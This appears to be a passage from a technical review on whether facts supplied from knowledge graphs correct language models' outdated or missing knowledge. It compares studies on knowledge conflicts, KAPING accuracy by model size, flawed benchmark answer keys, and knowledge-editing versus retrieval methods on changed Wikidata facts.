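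Dey and colleagues compared this study with MuLan, another 2024 study, which reached the opposite conclusion. MuLan selected Wikidata relations whose values change over time and wrote each altered fact as one line, "Imagine that [altered fact]". Dey and colleagues reproduced both findings. In MuLan's test, Llama-2 Chat adopted the new value for 52.4% of changing facts and 38.7% of facts with a single permanent answer.

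They then applied each study's method to the other's questions. MuLan's changing facts were still easier to override by DynamicQA's measures. Llama-2 Chat was persuaded in 79.5% of cases for changing facts, compared with 70.4% for permanent facts. DynamicQA's changing facts were harder to override for three of four models by MuLan's measure. In Google's Gemma 3 models, changing facts were easier to override for the 4-billion-parameter version (47.4% against 37.7%), but there was almost no difference for the 1-billion and 12-billion versions. Dey and colleagues conclude that the question is still open.

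MuLan seems more relevant to KAPING than DynamicQA does, because its facts really change and its one-line statements resemble triples. The outlook for correcting a model with supplied facts is therefore somewhat better than DynamicQA alone would suggest. But MuLan's phrase "Imagine that" encourages a model to treat the new fact as a hypothetical and answer accordingly, and the new values were random substitutes, not real updates.

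Jeripity Venkata also tested whether the number of edits predicts resistance, and found that it doesn't. In a regression with both predictors, popularity had a strong effect (β = −0.92) and the number of edits had none (β = 0.02, p = 0.89). Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the questions being about stable facts, such as a film's director or genre, where edits reflect editors' work on Wikidata rather than changes in the world. This is plausible but incomplete, since DynamicQA also drew its static and changing facts from PopQA.

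A difference in how the two studies counted edits may explain more. Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact, while Jeripity Venkata counted edits to the subject's whole entry. Rand Paul's entry, for example, can change every week without anyone editing the line that names his father. The studies also used very different models and measured resistance differently.

Neither of them tested the case that matters most, in which a recent model remembers a former value and the prompt supplies the current one. A direct test would start with real changes in Wikidata, such as the appointment of a new football coach, and keep those for which the model still names the previous holder. It would match them with stable facts about equally popular subjects and supply an invented new value for both kinds. The regression would then need one more term:

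log( p / (1 − p) ) = α + β log(v + 1) + γc,

where c is 1 for a fact that has changed and 0 for one that hasn't. A clearly negative γ would support DynamicQA, and a positive one would support MuLan. The experimenters could then supply the real current value, with and without its start date, to see how well the method works in practice. Large models may follow nearly every supplied fact, so the test would have to be big. Detecting a fall from 98% to 96% reliably would take roughly 1,100 facts of each kind.

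Real retrieved text may also cause fewer problems than these experiments suggest. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes a fact-checking study that used documents from the web. The documents rarely conflicted with what the models had learned, and the models resisted them less than they resist artificial examples. Conflicts will be more common in a program that looks up changed facts, because its purpose is to correct what the model learned.

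### Inside the network

Researchers have started looking for the source of these failures in the two main parts of a language model's layers. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so they can carry a name from a triple in the prompt to where the model is writing its answer. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately, and many researchers think they store much of the model's factual knowledge.

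Some attention heads mainly bring in information from the prompt, while others mainly retrieve what the model learned in training, though a head can do both. Jeripity Venkata credits this finding to Jin and colleagues (2024), as do Sun, Bai and Dredze. Jin and colleagues used it to reduce conflicts by switching off or adjusting particular heads. According to Jeripity Venkata, another group traced unsupported answers to heads that fail to retain what they have copied from the prompt and to feed-forward layers that add too much trained knowledge on top of it. The group confirmed both faults by intervening in the network.

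In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied triples by giving Llama-2 7B 5,000 one-hop questions about films. Each prompt contained up to 20 triples, always including those that lead to the answer, so retrieval couldn't have caused a wrong answer. They took two measurements while the model wrote its answer.

The first is how strongly attention concentrates on the triples that connect the question to the correct answer. It is the share of attention on those triples minus the share on everything else, averaged over all heads and layers. The second is how closely the model's internal state matches the supplied facts:

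SAS = (1/T) Σₜ maxᵢ cos(hₜ, gᵢ),

where hₜ is the vector for the t-th token of the answer near the end of the network, gᵢ is the model's vector for the i-th supporting triple, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. Li and colleagues split the answers at the median of each measure and counted the wrong ones in each group. They did the same for a set of two-hop questions.

| Attention on the answer's triples | Match with the supplied facts | Wrong, one hop | Wrong, two hops |
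|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Closer | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Higher | Closer | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| Lower | Weaker | 22.2% | 18.4% |
| Higher | Weaker | 10.9% | 54.4% |

Answers were most reliable when the model's attention was spread more widely and its internal state stayed close to the facts. More attention to the right triples went with more errors. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut, where the model focuses on the direct link between question and answer and underuses the surrounding facts.

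Li and colleagues conclude that a weak match with the facts is the more consistent warning sign, and that it reflects feed-forward layers falling back on parametric knowledge. The evidence for this is thin. On one-hop questions, the match had a correlation of only 0.15 with whether the answer was right, and attention had one of 0.05. On two-hop questions, attention separated right answers from wrong ones better than the match did. The vector hₜ also combines the output of attention heads and feed-forward layers, so it can't show which of them went wrong. Li and colleagues also didn't change anything inside the network to see whether the answers improved.

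Newer Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed the same general pattern. Li and colleagues also trained a program to detect wrong answers from the two measurements. Given one wrong answer and one right one, it ranked the wrong one as more suspect about 83% of the time for Llama-2 and 85% for Qwen2.5. However, the attention measure as they define it requires knowing which triples lead to the correct answer, and someone who already knows that doesn't need the detector.

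The study didn't include deliberate conflicts, so it can't explain why a model rejects a triple that contradicts its training. It does show that a small model can miss an answer supplied in its prompt. The claim that the old answer comes from the feed-forward layers is also uncertain. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the feed-forward neurons they examined with little effect on a model's predictions, and she suspects that the attention weights store knowledge too.

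## Accuracy gains by model size and question set

If a model uses the facts in its prompt, it should answer more questions correctly. In 2023, Baek and colleagues measured this improvement in eleven models, from a version of T5 with 0.8 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. These models are now obsolete, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but newer studies have taken up the question they raise of whether supplying facts matters less as models get bigger and know more.

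### The 2023 experiment

Each model answered WebQSP questions once with facts from Freebase and once with facts from Wikidata, and Mintaka questions with facts from Wikidata. Baek and colleagues compared the ten triples KAPING ranked most similar to the question with four alternatives: no facts, random triples about the entity in the question, the triples with the most common relations ("popular"), and facts the model first generated from its own parametric knowledge. The table gives the average accuracy of the eleven models.

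| Facts in the prompt | WebQSP, Freebase | WebQSP, Wikidata | Mintaka |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.9% | 26.2% |
| Self-generated | 22.7% | 26.4% | 22.4% |
| Popular | 33.5% | 34.8% | 28.0% |
| Random | 37.2% | 38.3% | 28.2% |
| KAPING | 47.9% | 50.7% | 32.3% |

In their abstract, Baek and colleagues say that KAPING beats the alternatives "by up to 48% in average", but they never explain the figure. It is probably the relative gain over prompting without facts across all three tests, since the KAPING averages add up to 130.9, which is 48% more than the 88.6 total without facts. The relative gains on the individual tests are 62%, 54% and 23%. The figure can't be in percentage points, because KAPING's largest average lead over any of the alternatives is 25 points.

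Asking a model to write down its own facts lowered accuracy on average, presumably because those facts contained the same mistakes it would have made in its answer. Random triples improved accuracy, providing 30% to 42% of KAPING's gain. They happened to contain the answer for about a quarter of WebQSP questions.

The largest model, GPT-3 175B, was an exception. Random triples lowered its accuracy by 7.0 points on WebQSP with Wikidata and by 4.8 points on Mintaka. It could already answer many of the questions correctly without added facts, so there were more correct answers that irrelevant facts could change.

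### How the answers were scored

Baek and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the name of a correct entity or one of its alternative names listed in the graph. This is reasonable for models that reply in full sentences. Exact match requires the reply to consist of the name alone, and by that measure Amazon's 20-billion-parameter AlexaTM scored close to zero with or without facts in the prompt.

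The drawback is that a wrong reply can count as correct if it contains the right name. One Mintaka question asks whether LeBron James or Steph Curry has won more "most valuable player" awards, and a reply that mentions both players counts as correct. This probably explains why T5 11B scored 92.8% on comparative questions without any facts in the prompt, when guessing should score 50% and the model scored only 10.2% on the set's generic questions. With facts, its comparative score fell to 65.9%, possibly just because it repeated both names less often.

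Questions that ask for a number have a similar problem. Random triples raised OPT 2.7B's score on these from 14.3% to 34.1%, even though random facts rarely help answer such questions. Triples contain many dates and other numbers, so a reply that copies them is more likely to include the right one.

Many questions also have several accepted answers, and naming any one of them counts as correct. According to *KARPA* (2024), a paper on another method for searching graphs, only 51% of WebQSP questions have a single answer, and 12% have ten or more.

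To check the automatic scores, Baek and colleagues read the replies to 30 WebQSP questions and counted those in which everything was true. Adding facts to the prompt raised the count from 7 to 17 for T0 3B, from 14 to 20 for T0 11B and from 22 to 26 for GPT-3 175B. The count for GPT-3 6.7B rose from 12 to 19, but its published results with facts add up to 40 replies instead of 30, so at least one of those numbers is a misprint. The check supports the general finding, although 30 questions are too few to measure how large the gains are.

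Small differences in the main results mean very little, because each model ran only once and Baek and colleagues tried two wordings of the question and reported the better one. GPT-3 6.7B's gain on Mintaka depended on the wording. In the main table, the facts raised its accuracy from 34.7% to 35.6%, using "Please answer the following question". With the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", the facts lowered it from 35.0% to 33.6%.

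The Mintaka test had 2,814 usable questions, so a score near 56% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. GPT-3 175B's gain of 0.5 points on that set could easily be due to chance.

### Do small models gain the most?

Baek and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more because they can store fewer facts. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained from KAPING compared with prompting without added facts.

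| Model (parameters) | WebQSP, Freebase | WebQSP, Wikidata | Mintaka |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (0.8B) | 27.8 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| T5 (3B) | 12.0 | 22.0 | 7.8 |
| T5 (11B) | 15.4 | 20.3 | 5.8 |
| OPT (2.7B) | 21.2 | 25.6 | 13.2 |
| OPT (6.7B) | 14.2 | 19.6 | 5.2 |
| OPT (13B) | 11.8 | 19.2 | 6.5 |
| T0 (3B) | 30.9 | 25.3 | 5.9 |
| T0 (11B) | 22.1 | 14.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-3 (6.7B) | 15.7 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| AlexaTM (20B) | 20.9 | 22.6 | 7.1 |
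| GPT-3 (175B) | 10.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Within the OPT, T0 and GPT-3 families, the smallest model gained the most on every test, though for T0 and GPT-3 the difference on Mintaka was negligible. But the smallest T5 model gained the least in its family on WebQSP with Wikidata. AlexaTM, the second-largest model in the experiment, was also an exception, with above-average gains on all three tests.

Much of the overall trend comes from GPT-3 175B. Without it, the correlation between a model's gain and the logarithm of its size is −0.48 on WebQSP with Freebase, 0.04 on WebQSP with Wikidata and −0.40 on Mintaka. With only ten models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

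The gain from added facts seems to depend on a model's existing knowledge as well as its size. GPT-3 6.7B and OPT 6.7B are equally large, but on Mintaka GPT-3 scored 34.7% without facts and gained one point with them, while OPT scored 27.2% and gained five.

A model that is usually right also has fewer errors left to correct, so it can't gain as many points. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of errors that the facts removed:

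share removed = (accuracy with facts − accuracy without) / (100 − accuracy without).

On WebQSP with Freebase, this is 26% for OPT 2.7B (21.2 out of 80.2) and 28% for GPT-3 175B (10.3 out of 36.4), so the large model did slightly better. The small model still did much better on the other two tests, with 34% against 6% on WebQSP with Wikidata and 16% against 1% on Mintaka.

Adding facts to the prompt made small models much more competitive with large ones. With KAPING, the three OPT models scored within four points of each other on every test, and the smallest model with facts easily beat the largest without them. On WebQSP with Freebase, T0 11B scored 62.9% with facts, almost the same as GPT-3 175B without them (63.6%), though GPT-3 is about sixteen times as large.

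### Why Mintaka scores improved so little

The gains on Mintaka were a third of those on WebQSP, mainly because retrieval found the right facts much less often. KAPING's ten triples contained an answer for 61% of WebQSP questions with Freebase and 64% with Wikidata, but for 25% of Mintaka questions. Dividing the average gain by these shares gives 0.30, 0.28 and 0.24, respectively. At the WebQSP ratios, the gain on Mintaka would have been about 7 points, close to the actual 6.1.

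KAPING uses only one-hop triples, and it improved OPT 13B's accuracy more on Mintaka's generic questions (from 33.6% to 40.0%) than on its multi-hop ones (from 16.8% to 17.3%). OPT 6.7B's accuracy on multi-hop questions fell slightly, from 12.7% to 11.4%.

Failed retrieval can also lower accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that GPT-3 6.7B was less accurate than it was with no facts on questions where none of the retrieved triples contained an answer. On Mintaka, retrieval failed three times as often as it succeeded.

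### Very small models

A model also has to be capable enough to use the facts it gets. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested this with nanochat, a family of small models. Their training text is public, so the study could search it for the answer to each question and select the questions whose answers appeared there. Instead of triples, it supplied an excerpt of about 200 words from the training text that contained the answer. The table shows average accuracy on questions from Google searches, as judged by another language model.

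| Parameters | Closed-book | With passage | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 billion | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| 1.9 billion | 22.5% | 48.4% | 25.9 |
| 2.2 billion | 27.7% | 52.4% | 24.7 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more from supplied text, because it multiplied accuracy by an average of 2.4 in the smallest models, 2.1 in the middle ones and 1.9 in the largest. These ratios are misleading because the smallest models still got 98% of the questions wrong and barely gained in percentage points. The middle and largest models gained about the same amount, and they are too similar in size to show much about a trend.

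Knowledge learned in training still helped when the answer was in the prompt. On a second question set, SQuAD, the 2.2-billion-parameter models were given the Wikipedia passage that each question was written for. They answered about 77% of questions correctly if the answer had also been in their training data, and about 72% if it hadn't. Irrelevant passages lowered accuracy, as irrelevant triples do. One model scored 49.2% with the right passage alone, 44.7% when one irrelevant passage separated that passage from the question, and 37.8% when four did.

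Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026), in *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, found a similar limit with triples. They gave three small models short stories about families and asked how two characters were related. Answering required following a chain of 2 to 10 family relationships.

| Prompt | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
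| Story only | 7.5% | 16.1% | 13.5% |
| Story and correct triples | 8.2% | 20.8% | 15.6% |
| Story and triples the model extracted | 6.0% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| Story and the correct answer as a hint | 34.2% | 62.8% | 59.2% |

Correct triples added less than five points. In the last row, the models often failed even when the prompt gave them the answer. A better retriever would help models this small little on questions with long chains, since they can't reliably combine the facts or even repeat a conclusion. The triples that Gemma 3 4B extracted from the stories made its results much worse, so using a small model to build the graph may lower accuracy.

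### Two opposing effects of size

These results suggest that model size affects the gain in two ways. A larger model already knows more of the answers, which leaves less to gain, but it is also better at using the facts it doesn't know. As a rough approximation,

gain = r(1 − k)u − h,

where r is the share of questions for which the prompt contains the answer, k is the share that the model would get right without help, and u is the probability that it uses a supplied answer that it didn't know. The last term, h, is the share of questions that it would have got right but now gets wrong because the facts distract it. The formula assumes that retrieval succeeds equally often for facts the model knows and facts it doesn't.

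An invented example shows how both very small and very large models can gain little. If retrieval succeeds for 60% of questions and distraction has no effect, a very small model with k = 0.05 and u = 0.1 gains 5.7 points, a medium one with k = 0.3 and u = 0.8 gains 33.6, and a large one with k = 0.9 and u = 0.95 gains 5.7. The very small model gains little because it rarely uses the supplied facts correctly, and the large one because it already knows most of the answers.

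*Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) is a controlled study of newer models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2. Its medical graph combined 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease with 80 invented facts that no model could have learned. The models could query the graph before choosing one of four answers. The graph added practically nothing on facts the models already knew. On invented facts, it raised accuracy from about 22%, roughly chance, to nearly 100%.

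The gain on invented facts was 75 to 79 points at every model size. These facts were absent from every model's training data, and all the models could use them when they were supplied. This is encouraging for correcting large models, because events after the cutoff are also missing from their training data. But the test was easy in other respects, since every query succeeded and choosing among four answers is easier than answering an open question.

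### Newer models on harder questions

Retrieval seldom works that well outside controlled tests. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) tested recent models on questions about pictures, where a model must identify what the picture shows before it can recall or look up a fact. On one group of questions, GPT-5.4 scored 32.0% closed-book, 42.3% with the better of two retrieval methods and 90.6% when given the correct evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.1%, 59.6% and 93.4% under the same conditions. The stronger model gained less from retrieval, but both could have gained far more if retrieval had found the correct evidence.

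The same test suggests that Gemini often had the necessary facts in its weights. It scored 93.2% in a condition labelled "Name", which appears to supply only the name of the pictured subject. If so, its main difficulty was recognising the subject, and a list of facts would have added almost nothing once it had the name. Recognising a subject from a picture is unusually hard, so the results apply less to questions in plain text.

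Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, tested a specialised subject. They wrote 42 questions about three documents on AI risk: the European Union's AI Act, a framework from the US standards agency NIST, and a list of security risks from the nonprofit OWASP. Each model first built its own graph from the documents and then used it to answer. GPT-4.1 mini compared the answers with references that Baldwin and Ghanavati had written, and rated them from 1 to 5. They tried two ways of organising the graph, one with a fixed set of categories and one in which the model chose its own. These are the average ratings over five runs:

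| Model | No graph | Fixed categories | Model's own categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.38 | 4.56 | 4.68 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.90 | 4.19 | 4.23 |
| Nemotron 30B | 4.29 | 4.49 | 4.45 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 3.79 | 4.25 | 4.34 |
| Granite 4 Micro (3B) | 3.29 | 3.56 | 3.48 |

All five models improved. gpt-oss 20B gained the most, though it wasn't the smallest model, and it started from the second-lowest rating. Granite got better at looking up definitions and at checking whether code complied with a rule, but its ratings on multi-hop questions fell from 3.5 to 3.4 with fixed categories and to 3.2 with its own categories. On the same questions, GPT-5 mini stayed at 4.7 or rose to 4.8.

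Only six questions were multi-hop, so these differences could be due to chance, but Baldwin and Ghanavati offer a plausible reason for Granite's trouble. Difficult questions required a model to search the graph step by step, and Granite found an average of only 0.5 useful entries per search, compared with 5.9 for GPT-5 mini. Granite's graph was also less complete, with 261 entries in the fixed-category version to GPT-5 mini's 567. The comparison therefore reflects how well each model builds and searches a graph, as well as how well it uses the facts.

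The study can't isolate the benefit of triples either, because the prompts also included the passages from which the models had extracted them. Many of the improved answers quoted the exact wording of a regulation. Models seldom remember such wording, and ordinary text retrieval could also have supplied it.

### Long answers

The answer in most of these tests is a name or a short fact. A longer answer can contain dozens of factual statements, some true and some false, so a single right-or-wrong mark isn't very informative. *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced OKGQA, a test with answers about a paragraph long. It has 850 questions of five kinds, which ask a model to describe, explain, predict, compare or evaluate something. One asks why Nixon chose to resign in 1974, and another asks how the leadership styles of Steve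 Jobs and Bill Gates compare.

The facts come from DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. For each question, the program collects everything within two hops of the entities it mentions, which is 8,213 triples on average. It reduces these to about 152 with a version of PageRank, an algorithm that scores each entity by how well connected it is to the ones in the question. An embedding model then ranks the remaining entities and relations by similarity to the question. The top k receive a score of

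p = max(0, k − rank + 1),

so first place gets k points and everything below place k gets none. The program puts the triples with the highest total scores in the prompt. It can also choose whole paths or a connected part of the graph, in which case it subtracts a cost for each added link to keep the selection small.

Sui and colleagues measured hallucination with FActScore and SAFE. Both use a language model to split each answer into simple statements. For example, "Gates founded Microsoft in 1975 and remained its CEO until 2000" would become at least two statements. FActScore then checks each statement against Wikipedia, while SAFE checks it with Google searches. Both scores are the share of statements that the source supports, so a higher score means less hallucination.

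| Model | FActScore, no facts | FActScore, triples | SAFE, no facts | SAFE, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% | 62.4% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.4% | 60.3% | 78.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.9% | 58.1% | 77.1% | 83.2% |

The gains were similar across all five models, at 16 to 17.5 points on FActScore and 6 to 7.5 on SAFE. GPT-4o, the strongest model, had the largest share of its unsupported statements removed, at 38% on FActScore compared with 29% for Gemma. Even GPT-4o seems to lack or get wrong many of the details in long answers, so model size reduces the gains less here than it did on short questions.

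The two measures give very different hallucination rates. Without facts in the prompt, 45% of GPT-4o's statements fail FActScore but only 18% fail SAFE. A true statement fails FActScore if Wikipedia doesn't mention it, so SAFE is probably closer to the real rate. FActScore may also exaggerate the percentage-point gain from supplying facts, because DBpedia triples steer the answer toward things that Wikipedia covers. SAFE has less of this bias and still shows an improvement.

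Neither measure penalises omissions, so a model could raise either score by saying less. That doesn't appear to have happened. GPT-4o mini rated the answers for comprehensiveness, and the rating for GPT-4o's answers rose from 65.4% to 70.4% with triples.

GPT-4o's FActScore fell slightly, to 54.3%, when the prompt told it to reason step by step but supplied no facts. Wikipedia passages raised the score to 69.5%, a little less than triples did. Whole paths raised it to 75.6%, more than separate triples did, and connected parts of the graph did about as well as paths. Sui and colleagues obtained these results with an intact graph and also tested deliberately corrupted ones.

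### Errors in the answer keys

Accuracy on WebQSP and CWQ is measured against reference answers, many of which are wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 sets by hand. They judged 52% of the sampled WebQSP items and 49% of the CWQ items to be correct, compared with an average of 57% across all the sets. The samples were small (100 questions for WebQSP and 300 for CWQ), so the true figure for WebQSP could be about ten points higher or lower.

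They found several kinds of problem:

- Some answers were never right. The key to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005.
- Some are outdated. For "Who is the president of Peru now?", WebQSP expects Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.
- Some are incomplete, so that a model can give a valid answer that isn't on the list.
- Some questions have no definite answer. "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could refer to several athletes, a character in *The Great Gatsby* or one in a comic strip.

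Exact-match scoring causes further errors. WebQSP's answer to "What is the Australian dollar called?" is "AUD", so the reply "Australian dollar" would count as wrong.

Graph-based systems can reach nearly 90% on WebQSP despite this many faults, as Foresight-over-Graph did with GPT-4o, partly because a system still gets credit for naming any entry on an incomplete list of answers. A more troubling reason is that the questions and the facts come from the same graph. A system that retrieves the old Freebase entry for Peru's president will answer "Humala", which matches the answer key.

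This can make a worse answer look like a gain. Suppose a recent model correctly names the current president without help and gets no credit. Given the Freebase triple, it changes its answer to Humala and gets a point. This counts as evidence that added facts improve accuracy, even though the triple replaced a correct answer with an outdated one. The audit doesn't establish how often this happens, but the risk grows as newer models learn facts more recent than those in Freebase.

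Other question sets leave little room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues judged nearly all of the answers they sampled from FreeBaseQA to be correct, but GPT-4o scored 90.4% on the set without a graph, which they attribute to the questions being simple. The set has been public since 2019, so the model may also have seen the questions and answers during training, and we can't tell from the score how much is general knowledge and how much is memorised test items.

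To replace these sets, Zhang and colleagues built a new one from Wikidata with 10,787 questions. A language model explores the graph from a starting entity, writes a question that requires several facts, and writes a SPARQL query for the answer. The program then runs the query and accepts the question if the result matches the model's answer. Of the 300 questions the researchers checked by hand, 96% were accurate. GPT-4.1 and recent graph-based systems achieved only moderate scores. Because each question has a query, researchers could rerun the queries later to update answers when facts change.

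### Missing facts and outdated ones

Even with a perfect answer key, tests that use Freebase would not show whether supplied facts correct outdated knowledge. Freebase stopped changing before developers trained any of the models in these experiments, so it can't contain a newer value than the training data. Any improvement from KAPING on WebQSP with Freebase therefore comes from supplying facts that the model never learned, learned wrongly or couldn't recall.

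That is useful evidence about missing knowledge but much weaker evidence about outdated knowledge, where the supplied fact also has to override an old answer the model learned.

A current answer to a WebQSP question can still be scored as wrong when Wikidata is used, because Baek and colleagues converted the Freebase answers to Wikidata using an existing list of matching entries. This changed the answers' identifiers but didn't update the answers themselves.

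## How prompting compares with model editing and text search on changed facts

Testing whether a method corrects outdated knowledge requires facts that changed after the model's training data ended. Freebase can't provide them. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less with Few-Shot Sequence-to-Sequence Semantic Parsing* (2023), which moved WebQSP to Wikidata, reports that most of the set's answers have changed over time. Wikidata and Wikipedia both publish dated copies, which several groups have used to compare ways of updating a model, including editing its weights, training it further, putting the new fact in the prompt and searching text. No published study seems to have tested KAPING-style triples this way with current models, so part of the comparison has to be indirect.

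### Building tests from real changes

Suppose that one snapshot of Wikidata contains the triple (s, r, o) and a later snapshot contains (s, r, o′). A program can compare the two and sort the facts into three groups:

- A stable fact has the same object in both, so o = o′.
- An evolved fact has a different object, so o ≠ o′.
- A new fact has an object only in the later snapshot.

*Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning* (2024) writes an evolved fact as (s, r, o → o′) and a new one as (s, r, ∅ → o′). Evolved facts test whether a method can override an old answer, while new facts test only whether it can add one. Stable facts show whether the update damaged knowledge that was already right. The changes need to come after the model's cutoff, because earlier ones may already be in its training data.

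The next step is to turn the changes into questions. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) accepts a question only if a SPARQL query on the newer snapshot returns exactly one answer. *AKEW* (2024) pairs each changed triple with a Wikipedia summary, so the same update exists as both a structured fact and text, although the summary doesn't always mention the change.

*DynaQuest* (Lin, Li and Ng, 2025) creates questions by comparing Wikipedia infoboxes, the panels of key facts beside articles, from different dates. France's infobox listed Gabriel Attal as prime minister on 1 September 2024 and Michel Barnier on 15 September, so the question of who holds the office has an old answer and a new one. Four half-month comparisons produced 22,586 questions, 55% about changed values and the rest about newly added values.

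Some edits don't reflect a change in the world, a problem that also affected DynamicQA. Editors sometimes correct typos or shorten "United States" to "U.S.", so Lin and colleagues had a language model check each difference and discard the trivial ones.

### Editing the weights or the prompt

Some knowledge-editing methods alter the model's weights. One of these, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a store of associations. A vector k represents the subject, and multiplying it by W gives a vector v that leads the model to the answer. To insert a new fact, ROME replaces W with the matrix Ŵ that minimises

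‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*,

where K and V contain existing associations and k\* and v\* represent the new one. The new association must hold exactly, and the others should change as little as possible. A later method, MEMIT, makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers.

Other methods don't change the model's weights. SERAC keeps new facts in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a question matches one of them. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt with the question and some worked examples. This closely resembles KAPING, except that IKE is given the right fact in advance, while KAPING has to find it and may include nine irrelevant ones with it.

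Mousavi and colleagues tested all four methods on real facts for which a model had given an outdated answer. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of its success on the original questions (E) and on reworded ones (P), which is 2EP/(E + P). This mean is low if either score is low.

| Model | Outdated facts | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54 | 17% | 33% | 4% | 49% |
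| GPT-J | 60 | 11% | 83% | 0% | 97% |
| Llama-2 Chat | 48 | 4% | 77% | 36% | 18% |

On Mistral Instruct, which had 41 outdated facts, IKE scored 92%. ROME and MEMIT broke the model, which then produced only special tokens instead of meaningful text.

Mousavi and colleagues call the performance of editing methods "very limited". That is fair in that no method worked on every model, but on three of the four models, the best method scored at least 77%. The difficulty is knowing beforehand which method to use.

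IKE's 18% on Llama-2 Chat is surprising because the correct answer was in the prompt. The worked examples may have been the problem, since adding examples to KAPING's prompt also lowered accuracy. Mousavi and colleagues didn't report a version without examples, so this explanation is a guess. They point out that IKE isn't entirely realistic, since it needs a relevant, current fact for every question. IKE's 97% on GPT-J shows how well a model can use a correct fact it is given, and a system that had to find the fact first would score lower.

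### Half a million updates in sequence

A model in use for months needs far more than 60 corrections. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a test called WikiBigEdit from successive Wikidata snapshots taken between February and July 2024. It has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches. Five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters received the batches in order.

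On Llama-2 7B, the accuracy of three methods that edit specific weights (ROME, a ROME variant and MEMIT) collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which keeps edited copies of weight matrices and chooses between them when answering, lasted longer, but by 10,000 updates it was no more accurate than the unedited model. These findings are consistent with MEMIT's good results in the DyKnow trial, which needed at most 60 edits per model.

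Thede and colleagues also tested two simpler approaches. For retrieval, they stored every update as a question and its answer, and put the two entries most similar to the user's question in the prompt. For continued fine-tuning, they trained a small adapter on each batch. In one version they then merged the result with the earlier weights:

w = 0.75 w(before) + 0.25 w(after).

Merging limits how far any one batch can move the model. These are the average accuracies of the five models over all the batches:

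| Test | No update | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | 45.4% | 97.1% | 52.8% | 63.3% |
| Reworded question | 43.3% | 84.3% | 47.2% | 58.3% |
| Question in a character's voice | 37.7% | 72.6% | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| Two-hop question | 40.1% | 48.6% | 36.7% | 47.4% |
| Similar fact, not updated | 45.0% | 54.1% | 37.7% | 55.7% |

Retrieval easily did best on single facts, but its 97.1% score is inflated because the memory contained the exact question the model had to answer. The 72.6% score on questions rewritten in the voice of a pirate or a detective is probably closer to what real users would get. KAPING's retriever has an even harder task because it must match a question to a triple rather than to another question.

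Plain fine-tuning worked fairly well for about the first 100,000 updates and then declined as new training overwrote earlier facts. On Mistral 7B, it reduced accuracy on the updated facts from 48.8% to 29.2%. Merging started more slowly but kept its gains throughout.

WikiBigEdit is better evidence about adding missing facts than about replacing outdated ones. Thede and colleagues discarded every case in which a subject and relation had more than one object. When a minister leaves office, Wikidata usually keeps the old name beside the new one, so this filter probably removed many of the changes that matter most for this comparison. The remaining questions include one about Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor, which can't have changed in 2024.

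### Facts that change together

When Ronaldo moved to Al-Nassr, other facts about him changed too, such as which country he plays in and who coaches him. Researchers call these knock-on changes ripple effects. Editing a model's weights to change only his club may leave its answers to those other questions outdated.

When one fact changes, a knowledge graph automatically accounts for many of the other facts that change with it. It doesn't need to store the country where Ronaldo plays, because a program can look up his club and then the club's country. Once an editor corrects the club, every chain of facts that includes it uses the correction. This helps the user only if the program retrieves the whole chain and the model combines its facts.

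Weight edits do badly on multi-hop questions, a known limitation of ROME and MEMIT according to *Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning*. But retrieval scored only 48.6% on two-hop questions in WikiBigEdit, barely more than fine-tuning with merging.

Thede and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. The first is that the program often missed the facts needed to answer a question. For example, one question depends on the facts that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, but it doesn't mention the iPod, so nothing in it resembles the second fact. The program found the first fact less than half the time, and both facts in only 10% of cases. The second cause is that even when both facts were in the prompt, the models did about as well as they would have with only the first.

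Following the chain one hop at a time, as Think-on-Graph does, would help with the first cause. The second may be less of a problem for current models, which reason much better than the 7-billion-parameter models in this test. None of the studies covered here tests either improvement on changed facts.

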